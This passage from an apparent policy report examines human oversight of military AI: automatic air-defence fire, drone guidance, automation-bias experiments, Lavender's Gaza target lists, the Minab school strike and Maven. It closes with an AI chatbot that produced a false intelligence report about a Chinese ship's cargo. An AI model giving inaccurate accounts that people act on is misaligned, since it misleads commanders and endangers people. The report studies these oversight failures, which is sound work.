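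TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation of the 2024 case. The Gettysburg was protecting an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea from drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, the rebel group in Yemen. Its captain decided to fire at what the crew had identified as an anti-ship missile, but the target was an F/A-18 coming in to land. The two people aboard ejected. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment had failed repeatedly during the voyage, but the sailors on watch did not know that it was down, and they ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the carrier group's first sign of serious trouble was when its lawyer noticed friendly tracks on the supposed missile. The investigators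 called the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him.

Two losses in the Iran war also look like human error. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, and all six aircrew survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that the suspected shooter is a Kuwaiti fighter jet, not a ground battery. On 4 December, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military described to Scripps News as "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (*F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'*, 2026).

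None of this shows whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer. Showing that would require counting mistakes per engagement under similar conditions. But the captain of the Gettysburg depended on the same faulty IFF data as his ship's computer, which suggests that a human check helps most when the person knows something the computer does not, such as the carrier's landing schedule.

### Deciding before the attack

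A captain who will have 2.5 seconds when the missile comes may have hours beforehand to decide where the ship's weapons may fire automatically, at what, and for how long. The order might allow automatic fire for the next 30 minutes at objects that approach from the north-west, fly below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second, and do not answer an IFF query. The minimum speed protects helicopters, and the maximum height protects airliners. The captain can consult the day's flight plans when choosing both.

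Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that as autonomy rises, human judgement moves into design and prior authorisation, and deliberation at the moment of action disappears. Much of that judgement may also belong to people far from the battle. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely settled by the time a force fields a system.

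Whoever wrote Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles had, in effect, decided years earlier what would count as an attack on a battery in Kuwait. The British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the known Iraqi threat. Tighter criteria might have saved the Tornado, but they could also have missed a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had. Choosing between those risks is a military judgement, and an intelligence officer in Kuwait was better placed to make it than a programmer in the United States.

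### When the situation changes after the settings are made

Suppose that twelve minutes into the half-hour the captain set, a friendly jet with a failed transponder returns low and fast from the north-west. It meets every condition for automatic fire. The order was sensible when the captain gave it, but it relied on friendly aircraft answering the identification query.

The Tornado was lost in much this way. Planners had written a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew can follow it only if they know about the failure. The F/A-18 was shot down because of a change in the settings. Commanders had added the standby rule as a safeguard, but combined with automatic mode, it turned an order to prepare into an order to shoot. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The Houthis then responded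 earlier than its crew expected.

A 30-minute time limit forces someone to look again, but it does not catch a change in the twelfth minute. Annett and Giordano propose compulsory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation, and degrees of autonomy that commanders can adjust to the risk. Checkpoints suit a campaign better than an incoming missile, because 2.5 seconds is too short for one. For air defence, it would be more practical to make the automatic mode depend on the conditions it assumes. If the ship's IFF equipment failed a self-test or its data link dropped, the system would sound an alarm and go back to requiring an operator's consent. An alarm would have alerted the Gettysburg's watch to a failure it did not know about. It would not have saved the Tornado, because that fault was aboard the aircraft. Going back to consent during a real attack may also lead to the loss of the ship,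 so the captain has to weigh that risk beforehand too.

### Drones in Ukraine

Slow drones leave a person more time to decide. The Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities cruise at about 180 km/h, the speed of the drone in the table. Since 2025, Ukraine has increasingly used small interceptor drones against them. A pilot usually steers the interceptor by camera, can see what it is about to hit, and can break off. The time budget subtracts the flight time of the defensive shot because nobody can recall a shell, but a pilot can use most of the interceptor's flight to check the target. This advantage shrinks against the faster jet-powered versions that Russia began using in 2025, and against mass attacks with more drones than pilots. Jamming is easier to leave on automatic because a mistake may bring down a friendly drone but seldom kills anyone.

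With attack drones, the difficulty is keeping contact with the weapon. Pilots fly small first-person-view drones through a camera and a radio link, which often fails in the last few hundred metres because of jamming or because hills and buildings block the signal. The usual solution is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks the target while the picture is still clear and a computer on the drone steers it the rest of the way. If the pilot marks a truck from 500 metres and the drone flies at 25 metres a second (again invented figures), the computer controls the last 20 seconds. The pilot has approved the attack and keeps a veto while the link holds. Once the link fails, nobody can call the drone off if a bus pulls up beside the truck or the computer's lock slips to a similar vehicle.

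A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable avoids this problem, because jamming cannot affect the cable and the pilot sees the target until impact. Both armies now use these drones widely, although the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Other drones rely more on software. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. US policy would class a drone that steers itself to a target the pilot has marked as semi-autonomous, and the V2U as autonomous. People make their last decision about a V2U when they choose where to send it and what it may look for, and the traffic in that area can change completely before it arrives.

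## How well do people judge a machine's recommendations?

A captain whose ship is under missile attack has 2.5 seconds to decide, while an officer reviewing a proposed strike on a truck usually has minutes. That is enough time to catch a machine's mistake, but people often miss it anyway. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied why by giving people a task and a machine to help with it, then deliberately making the machine err.

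People can trust a machine's recommendations too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it failed to flag, without enough independent checking. Under-reliance, which researchers usually call algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good machine advice. Operators with calibrated trust avoid both errors by trusting the system where it is reliable and checking it elsewhere.

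### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the machine did not flag

Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice, called an error of commission, and to overlook things because the machine did not flag them, called an error of omission. For example, an analyst might confirm a crane lorry as a missile launcher because the program labelled it one, or miss a launcher in plain view because it has no yellow box around it.

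In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when a computer aid misses events or gives wrong instructions. Aviation Today (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half the students also had a program that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the program was sometimes wrong. The program failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

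Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the fullest figures. Students using a program that announced events and gave instructions missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the program also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

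People using the program still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the students working alone. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the program handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the program would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. An aid can therefore raise the average score while causing mistakes that people working alone would seldom make.

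The students guessed that the program caught 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so exaggerated faith in it does not explain their errors. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. They apparently knew it could fail but had stopped treating the gauges as their own job.

Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 more students. Neither adding a second crew member nor attaching the word "Verify" to every instruction made a measurable difference. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission but not of omission. A headquarters that adds a second approver to each target file may gain less than it expects. But the second student also had a page of multiplication problems to do, so the result applies less to a legal adviser whose whole job is to read the file.

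Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In one simulator study that Aviation Today describes, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire alert, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots of highly automated aircraft were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. An officer who honestly reports having checked a target may therefore be wrong.

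In the same study, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. A rule that names the responsible officer may therefore not change how carefully that officer checks the machine's recommendations.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied decisions about killing, testing 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking the people in each picture as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, and the participant answered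 again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned that it could be wrong. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the 12 rounds.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identifications 58.3% of the time and the online group did so 67.3% of the time. In those rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The online group's fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing, because many of the answers they gave up had been right. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text. People who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies.

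Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real targeting. Participants had nothing to check once the symbol had vanished, so taking a second opinion was sensible. The online group also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They were wrong, but they had little chance to find out because nobody told them which answers were correct. The robot disagreed with them six times in 12, which was only a weak clue that it was unreliable, since a robot that was right nine times in ten would have disagreed four or five times. An analyst with a drone picture can zoom in or ask for another pass, so the experiment is a better guide to what happens when an officer receives a machine's verdict without the evidence behind it.

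### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which participants could check the advice. About 1,000 adults took part in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. In the harder rounds, one of the features was completely hidden.

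Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, based on a short quiz, their experience with programming and AI products, and how much they had heard about AI. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

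The middle group relied on the AI more, but not necessarily too much. The percentages include every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. On average, participants had identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than a coin toss, so most of them had good reason to want help. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the top of the curve is also based on very few people. The study supports the modest conclusion that people's use of AI advice depends on what they know about AI, and that the relationship is not linear. A single introductory lecture could make an operator more reliant on a tool without making them better at judging it.

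### Cadets and radiologists

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same aircraft test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and AI background.

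Before each suggestion, participants read either that its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. Cadets switched nearly twice as often after the first description, while civilians responded almost the same way to both. In the experiment, advice from the "tested" source was no more accurate than the rest, so although Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' behavior as a sign of calibrated trust, the cadets were calibrating to a label. Relying on such labels would serve them well in a force whose test reports are honest and up to date, but would mislead them if a supplier changed the model after the tests.

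The gap between the groups is large, but its cause is uncertain. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions in war, but it also selects them. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also not yet officers, and they were not tested in combat.

Radiologists are a better test of long experience. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The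 opening run of correct answers resembles the long quiet spells after which Patriot crews stopped questioning their computer. Real products may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

### Rejecting good advice

The main recent experimental study of military personnel found too little reliance on the machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, used a close replica of an AI targeting tool in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. This seems to conflict with press reports, cited by Keating, that Israeli staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender. Both may be accurate, because participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching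 and have no superior demanding more targets.

Reluctance to follow a machine's advice can also be justified. An officer who cannot see why a program recommends striking a house with a family in it has good legal reasons to refuse, even if the recommendation later proves correct. To show that reluctance is harmful, an experiment has to record whether the advice was sound and whether the person could have known this.

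Kahn and colleagues reported aversion, meaning the rejection of correct advice, in about 45% of rounds for both cadets and civilians. That figure needs careful reading. Only about half the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds would mean that people refused nine in ten good suggestions. The count probably includes the many rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer the person had already given. Kahn and colleagues also give a stronger example from a real war, in which the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode correct data from their own computer.

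People seem to resist machine advice most on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, presented participants with a military dilemma and advice from either a robot or a human. Many said they would take information from the robot but not moral guidance. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The pilots who shut down a healthy engine show that such statements are weak evidence of what people would do.

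Some operators may take little notice of the machine. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that cast doubt on the assumption, common to enthusiasts and critics, that soldiers will pay attention to a decision aid. In a study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants made fairly sensible use of a program that pointed out possible targets. It did not make them better at finding threats while they were alert. When they were tired, it seemed to keep their detection rate from falling, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

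### What a reviewer's errors do to a target list

Automation bias and aversion both affect which recommendations people accept. In an invented example, a program makes 1,000 recommendations, and 100 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 60 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 sound ones. A hurried reviewer rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 18 of the sound ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Approved | Wrong ones approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
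| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Hurried | 20 | 18 | 962 | 80 | 8.3% |
| Careful | 60 | 45 | 895 | 40 | 4.5% |

The hurried reviewer approves every strike that goes ahead, which satisfies any rule that requires a human in the loop, but the share of wrong strikes falls only from 10% to 8.3%. The careful reviewer lets through half as many wrong strikes but loses 27 more sound ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong strike hits a family and a lost one means waiting a day for another chance, but not if the targets are incoming missiles.

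To a commander who audits rejections, the careful reviewer may look like the worse one, because 45 of that reviewer's 105 rejections were mistakes. The commander may conclude that the reviewer should trust the program more. The pressure to trust it grows as the program improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an equally careful reviewer rejects 12 wrong ones and 49 sound ones, so about four in five rejections are mistakes. Most people would respond by rejecting fewer recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

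The kind of mistake a program makes also affects how people respond to it. Earlier research that *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) draws on found that, broadly, false alarms make people slower to act on an alert, and misses make them less willing to relax when there is none. In the earlier example of launchers among trucks, the detection cut-off is low and about a hundred of the 109 boxes on the analyst's screen are false alarms, which teaches the analyst to dismiss boxes. A high cut-off gives the analyst little practice in rejecting them.

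### Explanations and confidence displays

One proposed remedy is to have the program explain its recommendations. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion and led personnel to consider the recommendations more thoughtfully. Reduced aversion helps only if the extra approvals are sound. An explanation that raises approval of right and wrong recommendations alike makes the program more persuasive without helping reviewers judge it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review warning that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The tactics that worked best made people verify the output for themselves. For the truck, the analyst needs the picture, its date and the features that led to the match, because "91% match with known launchers" gives them nothing to verify.

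Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which people relied less on bad AI advice if the software made them think before seeing it or showed it only on request. An analyst could likewise label the truck before seeing the program's label. This would take extra time on every target, and an analyst who has already chosen a label may stick to it even when the program's advice is good.

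A confidence display gives each recommendation a number or a rank, which can save reviewers effort if it is accurate. Suppose the program in the table marks 200 of its recommendations as doubtful, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones. A reviewer who checks the doubtful ones carefully and hurries through the rest approves 52 wrong strikes, or 5.6% of approvals. If a careful review takes five minutes and a hurried one takes one, this takes 30 hours, compared with 83 for reviewing everything carefully. It prevents 70% as many of the errors made by hurrying throughout as a careful review of everything would. But if the marks are no better than chance, the 200 marked recommendations include only 20 of the wrong ones, and the reviewer approves 72 wrong strikes, almost as many as by hurrying throughout.

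People pay attention to such cues even when they are meaningless. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test of fingerprint examiners, who normally receive a list of possible matches with the computer's best match first. The researchers secretly shuffled the list, and the examiners spent longer on whichever print came first. A planner reading a ranked list of 300 attack options could be influenced in the same way.

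### Advice from language models

In nearly all these experiments, the machine's recommendation was a label or a one-line instruction. The newer tools in Maven write paragraphs, which are harder to review because one page may contain a dozen claims, only one of them false. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* argues that a fluent explanation can make advice seem more credible even when the reasoning behind it is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

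The closest evidence comes from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that, in a randomised trial, physicians who used a leading language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. No published experiment appears to have tested how serving personnel judge a language model's intelligence summaries or battle plans, although the false report on the Chinese ship suggests that the risk is real.

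### From volunteers to trained crews

Experiments on students and online volunteers are useful for showing cause. If researchers randomly assign who gets the program, and people with it miss 41% of events while those without it miss 3%, the program caused the difference. Such experiments can also compare designs cheaply, such as by testing whether a plain text box sways people as much as a talking robot.

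These results cannot give the error rate of a trained crew. Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that there was no reason to expect the public to differ from the personnel who would identify aircraft in a real crisis. Three years later, they found that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The Israeli personnel erred towards rejecting advice, while the pilots and radiologists followed false advice despite their training. Training therefore does not always make people better judges of a machine's advice. Their judgement also depends on whether they can check the advice, how often they have seen the machine fail, and what happens to them if they refuse it.

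Experimental conditions also differ from those a crew faces. Experimenters make their machines fail often, because studying rare errors would take thousands of trials. A crew may see one serious error in months of correct output, which probably makes it harder to catch. Crews also work with fatigue, rank and fear, none of which a 12-minute survey can reproduce. But they know their equipment, can phone someone, and have far more reason to care about the answer than students taking part for course credit.

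Armed forces could measure how well crews judge a machine's recommendations by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many the crews catch. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence in March that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users' judgement. A former senior official who had helped deploy AI in combat settings suggested that, given the urgency of fielding the models, "maybe that hasn't been put in place".

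## What happened to human review in Gaza and the Iran war?

In Gaza and Iran, reviewers were checking real targets, often under pressure to approve many of them, whereas volunteers in a laboratory know that nobody will die if they accept bad advice. People formally made the decision in each of the cases below, which raises the question of who could have caught the mistake and what they would have needed to see. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officers and officials who talked to journalists, because neither the Israeli nor the US military has published a full account of its reviews.

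### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli magazine +972 on 3 April 2024, is the main account of the Israeli targeting system of that name. Six Israeli intelligence officers described software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The total depended on the cut-off score the army chose.

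According to the officers, army intelligence staff tested the list by checking several hundred names by hand, and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to find out why the program had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male.

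That check could catch one kind of error. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. But the officers said the program also marked police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Any man marked wrongly would pass the check. The reviewing officer was best placed to catch these errors, but had no duty to open the raw intelligence that might have exposed them.

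If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no real link to Hamas. This is not a count of wrongful deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The number of errors could have been higher or lower, because the error rate in a sample taken at one cut-off may not hold at another. Lowering the cut-off adds people the program rated as less likely to be linked to Hamas.

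Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At five minutes each it takes about 3,080 hours, which 40 officers could finish in ten eight-hour days, so a shortage of time does not fully explain the 20-second reviews. A careful reading of the intelligence might need closer to an hour per name, which would have taken the same officers almost four months. One officer told Abraham that a junior militant did not justify the staff time. The army seems to have decided how much checking a low-ranking target was worth, and the reviewers worked within that decision.

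An approval could also go out of date. The officers described a second program that alerted them when a marked man entered his home. Hours sometimes passed between the alert and the bombing, and in some cases the man had left but his family was still inside. Catching that error required another check just before the strike, which the officers said did not always happen.

The Israeli military rejected this account in April 2024. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the legal definition and the army's own rules. Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name. The accounts of six anonymous officers and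 a statement of the rules are not enough to establish how common the short reviews were or whether anyone followed the rules. Records of how long each file stayed open and how many names reviewers rejected would help considerably to settle the question, but the army has not released any.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, about an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis written while the Pentagon was still investigating, counts three missiles. After the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

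Death tolls differ by source. Iranian state media had reported at least 175 deaths by 11 March, and Just Security gives at least 165. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Some American reports give a figure of about 120, which covers only children.

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, part of which was still in use next door. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report of 11 March carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, uses satellite pictures to show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017. It is also fairly certain that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. Munitions experts identified one in video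 of a strike next to the school, and the United States is the only country in this war known to operate them.

How the school became a target is less certain. The Post's sources said in March that a preliminary inquiry pointed to the US military and an error in its intelligence. One source said the building was on the target list as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

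In June, a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times and summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gave a fuller explanation. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

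Each site in the database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. Someone familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this school's entry was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, or Central Command's intelligence staff. This person's uncertainty suggests that each office could easily have left the job to the other.

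Between the analyst's note and the missiles, several people had a chance to find the error:

| Who could have caught it | What they needed to see | What is publicly known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The analyst in 2019 | Signs that the site had changed | Noticed and recorded them, but in an unconnected tool |
| Whoever maintained the database entry | The analyst's note, or recent pictures | Staff reviewed the building several times and left the entry unchanged |
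| Staff vetting the intelligence before the war | Recent pictures, online maps, business listings | This vetting is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did it |
| Reviewers in the last 24 to 48 hours | Old and new pictures side by side | It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison |
| The military lawyer and the approving commander | Evidence behind the label "military" | No one has publicly named who approved the target |
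| Whoever controlled the second and third missiles | Some view of the damage from the first | It is unclear whether anyone looked again between strikes |

The people with authority over the strike lacked the information they needed to question the target. A lawyer who opened the file would have seen it labelled as a military building, and Just Security concludes that a legal review based on that old label would not have exposed the error. The commander could have refused the target but would have needed a reason to doubt it, and the person who had such a reason in 2019 had no say over the strike.

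*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on interviews with former military officials to describe the last review before a strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd about a target would normally send it for analysis by image-recognition software, which can compare satellite pictures and find small changes. The best tool for detecting a change was therefore used only after a person already suspected one. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the separate entrances and the play area already existed, so a careful reviewer might have questioned the target even from the old picture.

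### A strike every 86 seconds

The speed of the campaign is the usual explanation for mistakes like this. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. A day has 86,400 seconds, so on average they hit one target about every 86 seconds. It is tempting to read this as the time someone spent reviewing each target, but it only measures how quickly the strikes followed one another. Review time depends on the size of the staff and on when they started:

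time per target = number of reviewers × hours each one works ÷ number of targets

In a hypothetical case, 100 reviewers who each work 12 hours could divide a list of 1,000 targets and spend 72 minutes on each one. Ten reviewers would have about 7 minutes per target. A single commander who had to approve the whole list in one 12-hour day would have about 43 seconds per target, regardless of the number of staff. Starting a week earlier would give the reviewers more time, but the commander would still have 43 seconds per target if the approvals all had to be made in one day. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the list or how long they took.

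The missiles hit the school so early in the war that planners had almost certainly chosen it in advance. Reviewers had at least a day or two to catch the error, and whoever maintained the entry had about ten years, so the pace on 28 February does little to explain it. The length of the target list may explain more, since the Post's sources said planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war and older targets may not have been vetted again. Skilled reviewers were also scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said in the June report that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

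Pace matters more for targets found after a war begins, because nobody has spent years preparing their files. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after a month, which means roughly 400 more each day after the first day. Former officials quoted by O'Connor say the software largely did what its makers intended, and the people using it may be unable to keep up.

### Was it the software?

Critics blamed AI within days of the strike. On 18 March, Albergotti reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed the humans who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the school was on a fixed site that the military had listed long before. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

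A week earlier, the Post had described a larger role for the Maven software, which suggested targets during the planning, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. A former senior defence official warned the paper against assuming that Maven had anything to do with the school, and thought the site had probably been on a list already.

The two accounts are compatible. People created the false label long before the war, but software using the same database could still have given the school coordinates and a rank without checking the label. Just Security raises the possibility that this made an old mistake look like the result of sound analysis. No public evidence shows that this happened to the school's entry, and officials told reporters early on that an AI system was unlikely to be the source of the error.

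The companies have said little. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The evidence that could confirm or refute this is in a Pentagon inquiry that nobody outside government has been able to read. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose Claude models Maven was using at the time, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, the models had played in the strike.

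Members of Congress have tried to get that evidence since March. In a letter quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), they asked: if Central Command used outdated intelligence, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. By then, O'Connor reports, press accounts citing US officials blamed over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, so the March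 explanation was no longer the only one.

The UN mission went further than the American inquiry reportedly did. On 17 September it said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strikes on the school and on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Just Security had argued earlier that a mistake caused by an old database entry, without intent to hit a school, would break the law of war but would not be a war crime under the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. What the planners knew is therefore central to whether the school strike was a war crime, and the Pentagon's files are the most likely place to find out.

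### More software to check the targets

Central Command responded partly by adding more AI. By 22 September, it had made dozens of changes to Maven with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more open-source information about civilian activity near a target, and the command has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

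With these changes, the comparison no longer has to wait for a person to become suspicious, which was the problem with the last review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 entries on a list of 5,000 planned targets are out of date. If the software flags 40 of those and 5% of the current entries, analysts have about 290 flags to check. At an hour each, that takes 290 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to check every entry by hand. The saving is valuable because of the shortage of skilled staff that Shanahan described.

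The other ten outdated entries would carry no flag, and experiments on automation bias suggest that people look less carefully where a machine has raised no alarm. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not remove targets itself, so someone still has to act on each flag. Maven also cannot correct the official database. If an analyst resolves a flag in Maven but the database entry stays wrong, the next planner who uses that entry may inherit the mistake, which is roughly what happened after 2019. Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval alone may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

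### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, produced using AI, that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. People caught the mistake before anyone acted on it. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four anonymous sources.

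According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

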